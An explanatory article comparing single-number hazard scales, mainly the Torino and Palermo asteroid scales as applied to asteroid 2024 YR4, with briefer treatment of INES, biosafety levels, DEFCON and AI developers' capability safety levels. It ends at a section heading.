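# Single-number hazard scales, from the Torino scale to AI risk levels

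## What hazard scales measure and who uses them

A hazard scale is a set of ranked levels that sums up a danger in one number, colour or name. Astronomers rate asteroids this way, governments rate nuclear accidents, and laboratories classify the rooms where they handle microbes. Since 2023, some AI developers have assigned levels to their own models. Most people who read a rating are journalists, officials, or staff who need to know which rules currently apply, and they see the level without the calculation behind it.

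In late January 2025, three centres that compute asteroid orbits, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and the NEODyS service in Italy, agreed that asteroid 2024 YR4 had at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. That put it at level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and was adopted by the International Astronomical Union in 1999. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a NASA review by Borzych (2025), counts only two objects at level 3 or above in 25 years.

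In the official wording, which NASA publishes, a 3 on the Torino scale means that an object has a 1% or greater chance of colliding with Earth, that the damage would be local, and that new observations will most likely bring the object back to level 0.

Much is missing, though. Level 3 covers any chance from 1% to 99%, according to Stahl (2025), in *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, so 2024 YR4 stayed at 3 while the estimate climbed to 3.1%, and it would have stayed there at 50%. The level also gives no date, place or size. For those a reader needed IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), a notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network. It gave a 1.3% chance, a corridor of possible impact points from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, a diameter of 40 to 90 metres, and blast damage as far as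 50 km from the impact site. The missing date matters more than it might seem. The text for level 3 advises attention by public officials *if the encounter is less than a decade away*, but the scale takes no account of the time remaining. Someone who knows only the 3 cannot tell whether the advice applies. (For 2032 it did.)

A reader also could not infer from the Torino rating what anyone would do. IAWN sent its warning under a separate rule, which applies when the chance of impact exceeds 1% and the object is larger than about 10 metres. The space agencies' planning group for asteroid missions has its own criteria, which Borzych gives as a chance above 1%, a size above 50 metres and an impact within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met all three criteria on the estimates available at the time, but the group decided on 5 February that it was too early to recommend missions. By 24 February, IAWN (2025)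 had lowered its estimate of the chance of impact to 0.004%, and the rating went back to 0.

### The terms

Specialists distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", though the words are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. An asteroid whose orbit crosses Earth's is one example. Risk also depends on who and what is in the way. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines it as the potential loss over a given period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The same asteroid poses a small risk over the middle of the Atlantic and an enormous one over Lagos. Torino levels depend on the chance of a collision and its energy, so they rate hazard rather than the risk to any particular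 town.

The UN definition of "hazard" leaves out armed conflict. Two of the best-known scales, the Doomsday Clock and the US military's DEFCON levels, grew out of the fear of nuclear war, so covering them requires a slightly broader definition.

*Probability* is the chance that an event happens in a stated period, such as 1.3% for an impact on 22 December 2032. *Severity* is how bad the event would be if it happened, such as blast damage out to 50 km. A scale that merges the two can rank the less likely event higher. In Stahl's guide, a level 6 asteroid has a chance of impact between 0.01% and 1% but could devastate the planet, so it may be a hundred times less likely to hit than the mildest case at level 3. The *background rate* is how often events of a given size happen on average, regardless of any particular threat. For an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4, ESA (2025) put this rate at one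 impact every few thousand years.

The Torino scale is *ordinal*, meaning that its levels are ranked but the steps between them need not be equal. The asteroid 2024 YR4 went from 1 to 3, skipping 2. Richard Binzel, the planetary scientist who created the scale, told Scientific American that with worse news it could have risen to 8, the highest level possible for an asteroid of its size. Levels 4 to 7 would not have applied, because they are for threats of regional or global damage. Because the steps are uneven, averaging a 1 and a 3 to get a 2 would be meaningless.

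On a *logarithmic* scale, each step multiplies the measured quantity by a fixed factor, often ten. Earthquake magnitude works like this. The US Geological Survey's *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?* gives an example in which a signal with an amplitude of 20 millimetres corresponds to magnitude 2, one of 2 millimetres to magnitude 1, and one of 0.2 millimetres to magnitude 0. Another tenfold drop makes the magnitude negative, which only means that the earthquake was very small. The Palermo scale, which specialists use for asteroids, also goes below zero. Infobae's *Día Internacional de los Asteroides* (2026) explains that a negative value means the asteroid poses less risk than the background risk from objects of its size.

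The distinction between *magnitude* and *intensity* also comes from earthquakes. Magnitude is the size of an event at its source, and intensity is its effect at a given place. One earthquake has a single magnitude but many intensities, which are generally stronger near the epicentre and weaker farther away. USGS considers magnitude more objective because it is based on instrument records. But its *Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* calls intensity more meaningful to nonscientists because it refers to what people at that place experienced.

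### Five kinds of scale

Numbered levels look alike, and people use them for at least five different jobs.

A *hazard rating* measures how dangerous a possible future event is, based on its probability, the damage it would cause, or both. For example, an object rated 3 on the Torino scale could hit Earth but usually misses.

An *event severity rating* is given after something has gone wrong. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events at nuclear sites or involving radioactive sources. *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) User's Manual* (2001), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calls level 3 a "serious incident". A level 3 event need not have hurt anyone, because one of the three grounds for a rating is damage to "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards meant to stop an accident. Under that heading, an IAEA leaflet includes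 events that had no direct impact on people or the environment. Torino 3, by contrast, describes an unlikely event that would cause considerable harm.

Biosafety levels are *containment levels*, fixed sets of precautions for handling something dangerous. A biosafety level 3 laboratory has controlled access, inward airflow and protective equipment for work with microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. The number describes the laboratory and its rules, so it stays at 3 even when nobody is handling microbes.

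DEFCON is a *readiness level*, a measure of how prepared US forces are to fight. It runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 at maximum readiness, so DEFCON 3 is a higher state of alert than DEFCON 4. The level changes when commanders change their orders, whether the danger that prompted the orders has grown, shrunk or turned out to be a false alarm.

A *capability threshold* is a described ability of an AI system that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first safety policy. Its AI Safety Level 3 covered, among other things, models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. This criterion describes what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone is trying to do it. Anthropic took the format from biosafety levels, so each number refers to both an ability and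 a set of precautions, and readers can easily confuse the two.

Some scales fit more than one of these kinds. A pandemic severity category, for instance, rates an outbreak that has begun but has not yet caused most of its deaths.

### The main scales side by side

| Scale | Year | Object rated | Range | Inputs | Rater | Does a level trigger an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino | 1999 | Possible asteroid or comet impact | 0 to 10 | Chance of impact, energy | Orbit-computing centres | Advice only; contingency planning "may be warranted" from level 5 |
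| Palermo | 2002 | Possible asteroid or comet impact | Open-ended, mostly negative | Chance, energy, time remaining, background rate | Orbit-computing centres | No formal trigger |
| INES | 1990 | Nuclear or radiological event | 0 to 7 | Effects on people and environment, on barriers, on defence in depth | Country where the event occurred | No |
| Pandemic Severity Index (US) | 2007 | Influenza pandemic | 1 to 5 | Share of patients who die | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Yes, advice on measures such as school closures |
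| Doomsday Clock | 1947 | Closeness to global catastrophe | Minutes or seconds to midnight | Expert judgement | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | No |
| Rio | 2000 | Claimed signal from another civilisation | 0 to 10 | Type of signal, manner of discovery, distance, credibility | Researchers in the field | No |
| San Marino | 2005 | Transmission from Earth into space | 1 to 10 | Strength and character of the signal | Researchers in the field | No |
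| Biosafety levels (US) | 1984 | Laboratory work with microbes | 1 to 4 | Danger of the microbe, type of work | The laboratory's institution, under national guidance | Yes, the level is the list of precautions |
| DEFCON | 1959 | Readiness of US forces | 5 to 1 | Military judgement | US defence leadership | Yes |
| AI developers' safety levels | 2023 | AI model | Differs by company | Tests of the model, judgement | The developer | Yes, stronger safeguards under the company's own policy |

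A "no" in the last column can reflect a deliberate choice, as with INES, which the IAEA explicitly says countries should not use to trigger an emergency response. There can also be informal uses despite a "no". Borzych reports that when the first calculations for 2024 YR4 gave a Palermo value above −2, the three centres alerted one another and checked the result before posting it, although the public scale does not require this.

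The people who use a scale can also differ from its intended audience. NASA describes the Torino scale as primarily a tool for public communication, but staff in its planetary defence office have a dashboard with a triangle that changes colour with the Torino level. Other specialists who could have used the rating were not watching for it. Borzych found that the astronomers who measure what asteroids are made of missed one asteroid's move to level 1 at the end of December 2024. Observers at an infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until 2 January, but they had not heard about the change.

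### Three tests

Scales this different need a common standard, and three tests will do.

- A scale is *informative* if knowing the level changes a reader's estimate of chance or harm.
- It is *actionable* if a level names an actor and a step.
- It is *hard to misread* if lay readers draw the inference its makers intended.

Whether a hazard scale is informative depends on what the reader already knew. An orbit analyst who had seen the 1.3% impact probability learned nothing from the Torino rating of 3, but a newspaper reader who had assumed that asteroids never hit Earth learned a good deal from it.

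To pass the test for action, a scale must tie its levels to specific steps. The description of Torino level 3 mentions attention from public officials, which is hardly a specific step. Biosafety levels pass almost automatically, because each is defined largely by the precautions a lab must take.

Whether people misread a hazard scale is an empirical question that its definitions can't settle. Well-meant comparisons can make misreading worse. Stahl likens the Torino scale to hurricane categories and says that it shows how severe an approaching danger is. But a category 5 hurricane already exists, while at Torino 5 nobody yet knows whether the asteroid will hit. In Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?*, an IAEA official compares INES to a thermometer, with level 2 as a slight temperature that calls for an aspirin. This suggests a treatment for each level, although the agency does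 not want anyone to use the scale for emergency response.

Meeting one test can make it harder to meet another. The Palermo scale accounts for more than the Torino scale does, including the time remaining before a possible impact, and it gives specialists finer distinctions. But a lay reader is unlikely to guess that a value of −2 is high enough to make three centres recheck their work.

Acting on a hazard scale requires sharp thresholds, which exaggerate small differences. In the first days after the discovery of asteroid 2024 YR4, the three centres' estimates of the chance of impact were within 20% of one another, but the two European centres' estimates corresponded to Torino 1 and NASA's to Torino 0. Anyone who compared only the levels would have thought the centres disagreed about whether there was a hazard at all.

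INES ratings also have a timing problem. A country can give a provisional rating and change it once the facts are in, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *INES Scale*. That suits a record of what happened, but people who live near a damaged reactor have to decide whether to leave before the rating is final.

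## The Torino scale: impact chance and damage in one whole number

Richard Binzel described his idea for a public asteroid rating to the astronomer Carl Sagan over dinner in 1992, according to *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005). He presented a "Near-Earth Object Hazard Index" at a United Nations conference in 1995, but it did not catch on. A reworked version was better received at a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian) in June 1999, and the International Astronomical Union endorsed it the next month. At that point no asteroid had ever rated above 1, and all known asteroids rated 0, according to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*.

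Binzel wanted a number that a reporter could look up without calling an astronomer. He told Rayl that a scientist still has to explain the number with other measures of asteroid risk, but with the Torino scale "the interpretation is all done ahead of time". That meant deciding in advance, for any object that might be found, how much extra damage should count as much as a given increase in the chance of impact.

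### The chart behind the levels

In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel bases the level on the probability of a collision and the object's kinetic energy at impact. On a chart with energy on one axis and probability on the other, every possible impact is a point. Binzel divides the chart into regions and gives each one a whole number. The grid below is a simplified version, with energies in megatons of TNT (Mt). For comparison, estimates for the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia range from 3 to 10 Mt.

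| Chance of impact | 1 to 100 Mt (local damage) | 100 to 100,000 Mt (regional) | Over 100,000 Mt (global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1% to 99% | 3 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Under 1% | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1, 2 or 6 |

Anything under 1 Mt is a 0, however likely it is to hit.

Where a cell holds more than one number, sloping borders run through it. To find the level there, take the energy *E* in megatons and the probability *p* as a fraction, and compute

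*E* × *p*^1.5

In the bottom row, an object is at level 0 if the result is under 0.0001, level 1 from 0.0001 to 0.1, level 2 from 0.1 to 100, and level 6 at 100 or more. In the middle row, 100 also separates level 4 from level 5.

Because of the slope, a bigger object reaches a given level at a lower chance of impact. A 1 Mt object enters level 1 at about one in 500, and a 100,000 Mt object at one in a million. Binzel chose this slope because small impacts are common and large ones are rare. He meant level 1 to cover chances comparable to the yearly background rate of impacts by objects of the same size.

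Not all specialists liked how the Torino scale weighs energy against probability. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, preferred to multiply the two to get the expected energy. By that measure, the boundaries between Torino levels understate the risk of very large impacts and overstate that of small ones. On the border of level 1, a 1 Mt object has an expected energy of about 0.002 Mt and a 100,000 Mt object has one of 0.1 Mt, nearly fifty times as much, yet both get the same number. The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale* also treats impacts with global consequences as the greater risk, although they are much less likely. Still, Chesley and colleagues did not call the scale inadequate for its purpose. They thought its simplifications were awkward for specialists but made it better at reaching a wide audience.

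Each level has a short description. The table condenses the revised descriptions on NASA's web page, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*. Astronomers revised the wording to calm the public but did not change how the levels are calculated.

| Level | Zone | Meaning | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, no hazard | Chance effectively zero, or a body that burns up in the atmosphere | None |
| 1 | Green, normal | Routine discovery, collision extremely unlikely | No cause for public attention or concern |
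| 2 | Yellow, for astronomers | Somewhat close pass, collision very unlikely | Attention by astronomers only |
| 3 | Yellow | 1% or greater chance of local destruction | Attention by public and officials if under a decade away |
| 4 | Yellow | 1% or greater chance of regional devastation | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Orange, threatening | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Government contingency planning may be warranted if under a decade away |
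| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | The same, if under three decades away |
| 7 | Orange | Very close encounter, unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | International contingency planning, if this century |
| 8 | Red, certain collision | Local destruction, as happens every 50 to several thousand years | None |
| 9 | Red | Regional devastation, as happens every 10,000 to 100,000 years | None |
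| 10 | Red | Global climatic catastrophe, once per 100,000 years or less often | None |

The scale's text gives advice only up to level 7. For the higher levels, where a collision is certain, it describes only the damage and how rare such events are. Presumably Binzel thought that governments would not be relying on the scale for advice by then.

Because levels 8 to 10 require a near-certain impact, a lower level can cover a wide range of probabilities, and its description may not fit all of them. A level 3 rating is described as most likely to return to 0, which is sound when the chance of impact is 1% or 3% but would be badly wrong at 80%.

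Binzel limited the scale to the coming century, so an impact predicted for 2150 has no Torino level. He also recommended that astronomers always report the level with the date of the encounter.

He acknowledged in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* that impact prediction has several dimensions and that there is "no unique or perfect translation" of it into one. Another astronomer could have drawn the borders elsewhere and justified them equally well. *2024 YR4* (2026), a study of old images that might show the asteroid, calls the scale "semi-arbitrary", which seems fair.

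### Placing 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a good worked example because most of the numbers are public. The first step is to find its impact speed. It would approach the Earth at 13 km/s, and the Earth's gravity would accelerate it to about 17 km/s by impact.

The next step is to estimate the asteroid's mass, which is much less certain. Astronomers rarely know an asteroid's density, and they usually infer its size from its brightness, so a large, dark asteroid can look the same as a small, shiny one. Chesley and colleagues propose a standard density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre for asteroids of unknown composition. At that density, a sphere 60 metres across weighs about 290,000 tonnes.

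The asteroid's kinetic energy, half its mass times the square of its speed, is about 4.2 × 10^16 joules, or 10 megatons of TNT. With that energy and a peak impact probability of 3.1%, the asteroid is in the middle row and left-hand column of the grid, which is level 3.

During the alert, astronomers knew only that the asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so that range corresponds to 3 Mt to 34 Mt. The coarseness of the scale was an advantage in this case, because the whole range lies in the same column and the elevenfold uncertainty in energy made no difference to the level.

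Borzych says level 3 applies to objects larger than 50 metres, but under the formula the lower limit is 1 Mt, or a diameter of about 28 metres at this speed and density.

At the same 3.1% probability, the asteroid would reach level 4 if it were about 130 metres across, with an impact energy of 100 Mt. It would need to be about 730 metres across for level 5 and 1.3 kilometres for level 7. Apophis, which is 335 metres across, reached level 4 in 2004, with a peak probability of 2.7%.

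The same arithmetic explains why 2024 YR4, a 10 Mt object, jumped from level 1 to level 3. Level 2 covers only impact probabilities under 1%, and at those probabilities only objects of more than 100 Mt score high enough to reach it.

### From discovery to level 3

A survey telescope in Chile, part of the NASA-funded ATLAS network, found the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach, at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. Within twelve hours other telescopes had confirmed it and an automated system had named it.

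The first calculations gave a chance of about 0.05% for an impact in 2032. For an object of 10 Mt, that is almost exactly on the border between levels 0 and 1, so centres with very similar estimates published different levels. More observations on 28 and 29 December settled the rating at level 1, and NASA's planetary defence office heard about it on the morning of 31 December.

Nobody was alarmed, because asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and further observations usually return them to 0 quickly. But this asteroid's estimated chance of impact kept rising. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who computes orbits for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), simulated how the estimate might change and found a 70% chance that it would pass 1%.

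On 21 January, precise position measurements from the Very Large Telescope in Chile raised the impact probability further. The next day Paul Chodas, who directs the JPL group, wrote that it could reach 4 or 5 percent before "(hopefully) dropping to zero". On 27 January all three computing centres agreed that it had passed 1%, and the rating rose to 3. According to *2024 YR4*, only two asteroids had previously been rated above level 1. They were Apophis and 2004 VD17, which spent three months at level 2 in 2006.

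### Why the chance rises before it collapses

The estimated probability of an impact usually climbs for a while even when the asteroid is going to miss, so a rising estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the asteroid will hit.

Astronomers calculate a long, thin region of space that contains the object's possible positions on the day of the encounter. The probability of impact is the share of that region that the Earth covers, with more weight on the likelier positions. New observations shrink the region.

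Suppose, for simplicity, that all positions along the region are equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 km across, so if it lies somewhere inside a region 1.3 million km long, it covers 1% of the length, and the chance of impact is 1%. If a few weeks of observations shrink the region to 430,000 km and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If the region then shrinks to 200,000 km and the Earth is outside it, the chance drops to almost zero, possibly within days.

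If the asteroid is going to hit, the probability at first rises just as it can before a miss. As the uncertainty region shrinks, the Earth fills more and more of it, and the probability rises through 3% and 10% and eventually to 100%. During the rise, people have only the odds to tell the two cases apart. At 2%, Binzel told Rayl, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the threat will go away once there are enough data.

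The January estimate already allowed for both a likely modest rise and a likely later fall to zero, which cancelled out on average. The experts therefore had no reason to raise the number straight away, even though they expected it to rise.

By the end of the 2025 observations, the prediction put 2024 YR4 about 269,000 km to one side of the Earth, measured along the direction in which its position was least certain. The standard error was 23,000 km, so the Earth was far outside the range of likely positions.

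### The 1% rule

When the probability passed 1%, two notification rules applied. A 2017 NASA policy directive requires the agency's planetary defence office to inform the rest of the US government once an object crosses set thresholds, though the office has wide discretion over the timing. IAWN's rule comes from criteria submitted to the UN committee on outer space the same year, and it also requires a second notice if the probability falls back below 1%.

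On the evening of 28 January, NASA's office notified the agency's leadership and the federal emergency management agency, and one minute later the White House science office, the Space Force and the State Department. The message to NASA's leadership included the sentence "This is not an exercise." The next evening IAWN notified the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and the space agencies' planning group, the first time it had done so outside a drill. The UN office passed the notice to member states on 30 January, three days after the centres' agreement.

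Level 3 also starts at 1%, so the new rating and the notices arrived together, but an asteroid can qualify for a notice without reaching level 3. A 15-metre asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting would be large enough for an IAWN notice, but at the speed of 2024 YR4 it would carry about 0.16 Mt of energy and its Torino level would be 0.

The notice contained a warning that the Torino number could not convey. The asteroid would fade from view in April 2025 and would not be observable again until June 2028. By the time it faded, IAWN wrote, the probability might have risen to "a couple tens of percent", although a fall below 1% was more likely. If it had risen that much, governments would have had to decide whether to prepare a space mission while getting no new data for three years.

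### Telescope time and the fall to level 0

The obvious remedy was more observations, but the asteroid was getting harder to observe. By the day of the notice it was so faint that only telescopes with mirrors of about 2 metres or more could measure its position usefully, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). The full moon then stopped all observations from 9 to 15 February. Afterwards, astronomers had to use some of the world's largest telescopes, where they normally compete for time months in advance.

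Observatories reserve some telescope time for urgent requests, and they gave it generously. In early February, the director of Gemini South, an 8-metre telescope in Chile, granted discretionary time. Astronomers also used the Keck telescopes in Hawaii and the Very Large Telescope, and scheduled observations with the James Webb Space Telescope for the spring. IAWN ran a web page where observers shared their plans, so that they did not all measure the asteroid on the same night.

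It is harder to say how much of this was due to the level 3 rating. A proposal to use the Very Large Telescope was accepted on 20 January, a week before the rating changed. Andrew Rivkin, who led the Webb proposal, had heard about the asteroid on 14 January from Rusty Schweickart of the B612 Foundation, a private group concerned with asteroid impacts, and NASA had encouraged him to apply. Both steps came while the asteroid was at level 1. People acted at least as much because of the rising probability as because of the level 3 rating, and they heard the news largely through personal contacts.

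JPL's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, after it added one position from the Nordic Optical Telescope in the Canary Islands and another from the Magdalena Ridge Observatory in New Mexico. That evening, a new measurement from Arizona lowered the estimate to 2.5%. By 20 February it was well under 1%. Four days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) reported no significant potential for an impact in the next century.

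Micheli and colleagues attribute the drop to the large-telescope observations from the second half of February. The Very Large Telescope made the last ground-based detection of the asteroid on 23 March, which required combining 55 images. Three days later, Webb observations narrowed the estimated diameter to 60 metres, give or take 7.

### What NASA's review found

NASA commissioned its review of the episode in early March 2025. Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the planetary defence office, interviewed 36 specialists and went through some 900 emails. He judged the response a success. The notices went out as the rules required, the centres checked one another's data while keeping their own methods, and NASA and ESA gave the public consistent information. At least 63 observatories contributed more than 500 observations.

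The main weakness was in the alerts at level 1. Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of missed the change, and so did others. Larry Denneau, the ATLAS astronomer who had first reported the object, did not learn until mid-January that it was unusual. He and a colleague then searched their own archive and found a faint streak from 25 December that helped to refine the orbit. Staff at the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid positions, did not know at first why they were being asked to replace old measurements.

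The operators of the Goldstone radar in California were also unaware. Radar measures an asteroid's distance very precisely, and a detection in late December could have kept 2024 YR4 from reaching level 1. A prompt alert at level 1 would have come too late, because Goldstone could detect the asteroid only until 29 December, just as the analysts were confirming the level. To reach the three operators in time, someone would have had to text them during the holidays about an object that still seemed ordinary. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have seen the asteroid for a few days longer, possibly until 2 January, and would have had a reasonable chance of preventing level 3.

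NASA and IAWN tested a fix almost immediately. When the asteroid 2025 FA22 reached level 1 on 25 April 2025, an experimental system sent an automatic alert, and IAWN opened a chat channel for observers. The asteroid returned to level 0 within days.

Such alerts may come too often. Two new instruments, the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, should together find near-Earth objects at about ten times the current rate. Experts told Borzych they expect anywhere from several additional level 1 cases a year to one a month. If each case triggers a message to every radar operator, the operators may stop reading the messages.

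Some of the other repairs addressed more routine problems. About a fifth of the data arrived in an old format with no room for error estimates, so analysts had to give some good measurements less weight than they deserved. A few observatories were using outdated star catalogues, and the JPL calculations had for some time depended heavily on one man in Idaho.

The review also found a mismatch between the levels and the actions people had rehearsed for them. In exercises, planners had traditionally started work on a deflection mission at level 1. With a real asteroid this proved premature, and even at level 3 the space agencies chose to wait for more data. Borzych recommended changing the exercises to match. Specialists had attached the deflection step to level 1 themselves and dropped it when it first mattered, so the Torino levels are a weaker guide to action than the scale's text suggests.

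### What the rating leaves out

Chesley and colleagues point out that an impact 90 days away gets the same score as an otherwise similar one 90 years away. Binzel's remedy is to always give the date with the score, which works as long as people who repeat the score also repeat the date.

The 1 Mt floor excludes some impacts that cause injuries and damage. In 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with an energy of roughly 0.5 Mt, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. Even if astronomers had predicted the impact with certainty, its Torino level would have been 0.

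The scale also covers only the Earth. As the chance of an Earth impact fell in early 2025, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same day in 2032 rose, for the same geometrical reason, to 3.8% and then 4.3%. The asteroid had been a 3 at that probability when the possible target was the Earth, but it was a 0 when the target was the Moon. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. A lunar impact could still have affected satellites in Earth orbit and astronauts on or near the Moon, according to de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*.

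They settled the question with the Webb telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026, when the asteroid was far too faint for any instrument on the ground. Three groups within the team measured its position independently and agreed closely. On the new orbit, 2024 YR4 will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, with a standard error of 800 km. Without Webb, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 to find out.

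## The Palermo scale: comparing one threat with the background rate

In early March 2025, the European Space Agency's list of asteroids and comets with some chance of hitting the Earth contained 1,757 objects, according to ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). Nearly all such objects are at Torino level 0, so the Torino scale doesn't help astronomers decide which of them to observe on a given night. Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo scale for specialists making that decision, not for the public. They first presented it in 2001 in Palermo, where the first asteroid was discovered two centuries earlier.

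A Palermo value compares one predicted impact with the background risk over the same period.

### The formula

The Palermo value *P* is

*P* = log₁₀ [ *p* / (*f* × *T*) ]

Here *p* is the probability of the predicted impact and *T* is the number of years until it would happen. The background rate, *f*, is the average number of impacts per year with at least the same energy. Chesley and colleagues calculate it as

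*f* = 0.03 × *E*^−0.8

with the energy *E* in megatons. This gives one impact of at least 1 Mt every 33 years, one of at least 10 Mt every 210 years, and one of at least 1,000 Mt every 8,400 years.

Multiplying *f* by *T* gives the expected number of such impacts during the wait. When that number is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one. The fraction in the brackets, called the relative risk, is therefore the chance of this impact divided by the chance of any impact at least as large in the same period. The logarithm makes relative risks easier to handle, since they ranged in early cases from below one in 100 billion to above one in ten.

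At −2, the predicted impact is 1% as likely as a background impact. At 0 the two are equally likely, and at +2 the predicted impact is 100 times as likely. As a rough guide, NASA's *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* says that predicted impacts rated below −2 have no likely consequences, those from −2 to 0 merit careful monitoring, and those above 0 generally merit some concern.

Binzel had already suggested this ratio for specialists. Chesley and colleagues justified it in terms of energy. They divided the expected energy of the predicted impact, *p* × *E*, by the energy that background impacts of similar size would deliver on average over the same years. They had to choose a range of sizes to count as similar. If it runs from 0.54 to 1.87 times *E*, the constants cancel and the result is exactly *p* / (*f* × *T*). The value can therefore be interpreted equally well in terms of the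 chance of an impact or expected energy.

### Several possible dates

Many asteroids could hit on more than one date. Palermo values are logarithms, so adding them directly would be wrong. Two dates at −2 each add 1% of the background risk, which makes 2%, or −1.7. In general, the combined value is

*P* = log₁₀ (10^*P*₁ + 10^*P*₂ + …)

In early 1998, the asteroid 1997 XF11 had eight possible impacts between 2039 and 2048. The 2040 impact had a Palermo value of −0.45, and all eight together came to −0.34, so the other seven added little to the total. 2024 YR4 also had a second possible impact date, in 2047, with a low probability. De Wit and colleagues report that the Webb observations of February 2026 ruled out that impact and any other Earth impact in the next 100 years.

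The relative risks of several asteroids can be added in the same way. In theory, the total for all asteroids and comets should be exactly 1, but it is usually much lower because the searches look only 50 to 100 years ahead.

### Apophis and 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2004, Apophis had a 1 in 37 chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029, which was 24.3 years away. For an object of its estimated energy, about 1,500 Mt, the formula gives one background impact about every 11,500 years, or a 1 in 472 chance over 24.3 years. The chance of an Apophis impact was therefore about 12.8 times the background chance, and the logarithm of 12.8 is 1.1. ESA lists the peak as +1.07, the highest value in the scale's history.

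For 2024 YR4, the date is 18 February 2025, when the estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1% with 7.8 years to go. The energy estimate at the time was 7.7 Mt, according to Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032*. (The 10 Mt in the Torino example uses the larger diameter that Webb measured later.) Rounding to 8 Mt, the steps are:

- *f* = 0.03 × 8^−0.8 = 0.0057 a year, or one impact every 176 years
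- *f* × *T* = 0.0057 × 7.8 = 0.044
- *p* / (*f* × *T*) = 0.031 / 0.044 = 0.70
- *P* = log₁₀ 0.70 = −0.16

JPL published −0.18, and most of the difference is due to rounding. ESA published −0.20, which matches the result of the same calculation using ESA's peak estimate of the chance of impact, 2.8%, as reported in its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

### Below the background at Torino 3

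2024 YR4 was at Torino level 3 for more than three weeks, yet its published Palermo value never reached 0. These are the five highest peaks on ESA's list:

| Object | Palermo value | Torino level | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | +1.07 | 4 | 2029 |
| 2002 NT7 | +0.18 | 1 | 2019 |
| 1950 DA | +0.17 | Undefined, over 100 years away | 2880 |
| 2024 YR4 | −0.20 | 3 | 2032 |
| 2004 VD17 | −0.23 | 2 | 2102 |

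The Palermo formula gave a 4.4% chance that some other object of at least 8 Mt would hit the Earth before the end of 2032. That is more than the asteroid's own 3.1% chance, so its Palermo value is negative. The Torino level does not include this comparison. ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) attributed the asteroid's lower Palermo rank mostly to its small size. Small asteroids hit more often, so the background rate used for comparison is higher.

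A negative value can still mean a large added risk. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) describes negative values as a small addition to the expected impacts. That is true at −2, which adds 1%, but −0.2 adds 63%. The danger from 2024 YR4 was in addition to the background risk. ESA's March newsletter called the case "not so unusual" because objects of this size hit every few centuries. Even if that rate is right, a warning this serious was unusual, since no object had scored higher in two decades.

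An official or a newspaper reader can learn from Torino 3 that there is at least a 1% chance of local destruction. The Palermo value of −0.2 is more useful to orbit specialists, who can see from it that this object belongs at the top of the observing list. The asteroid also stood out earlier on the Palermo scale. The first estimate of its impact probability, 0.05%, corresponds to a Palermo value of about −1.96, just above the −2 at which the computing centres check one another's work. Its Torino level was then 0 or 1.

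Someone planning an evacuation needs more information than the Torino and Palermo scales provide. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) notes that both scales use energy as a stand-in for harm and don't calculate the consequences, which depend on where the object lands.

The claim that the asteroid stayed below the background also depends on its assumed size. Its peak Palermo value would have been about −0.5 if it were 40 metres across and about +0.35 if it were 90 metres across. The Torino level was 3 across that range.

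### A different background rate

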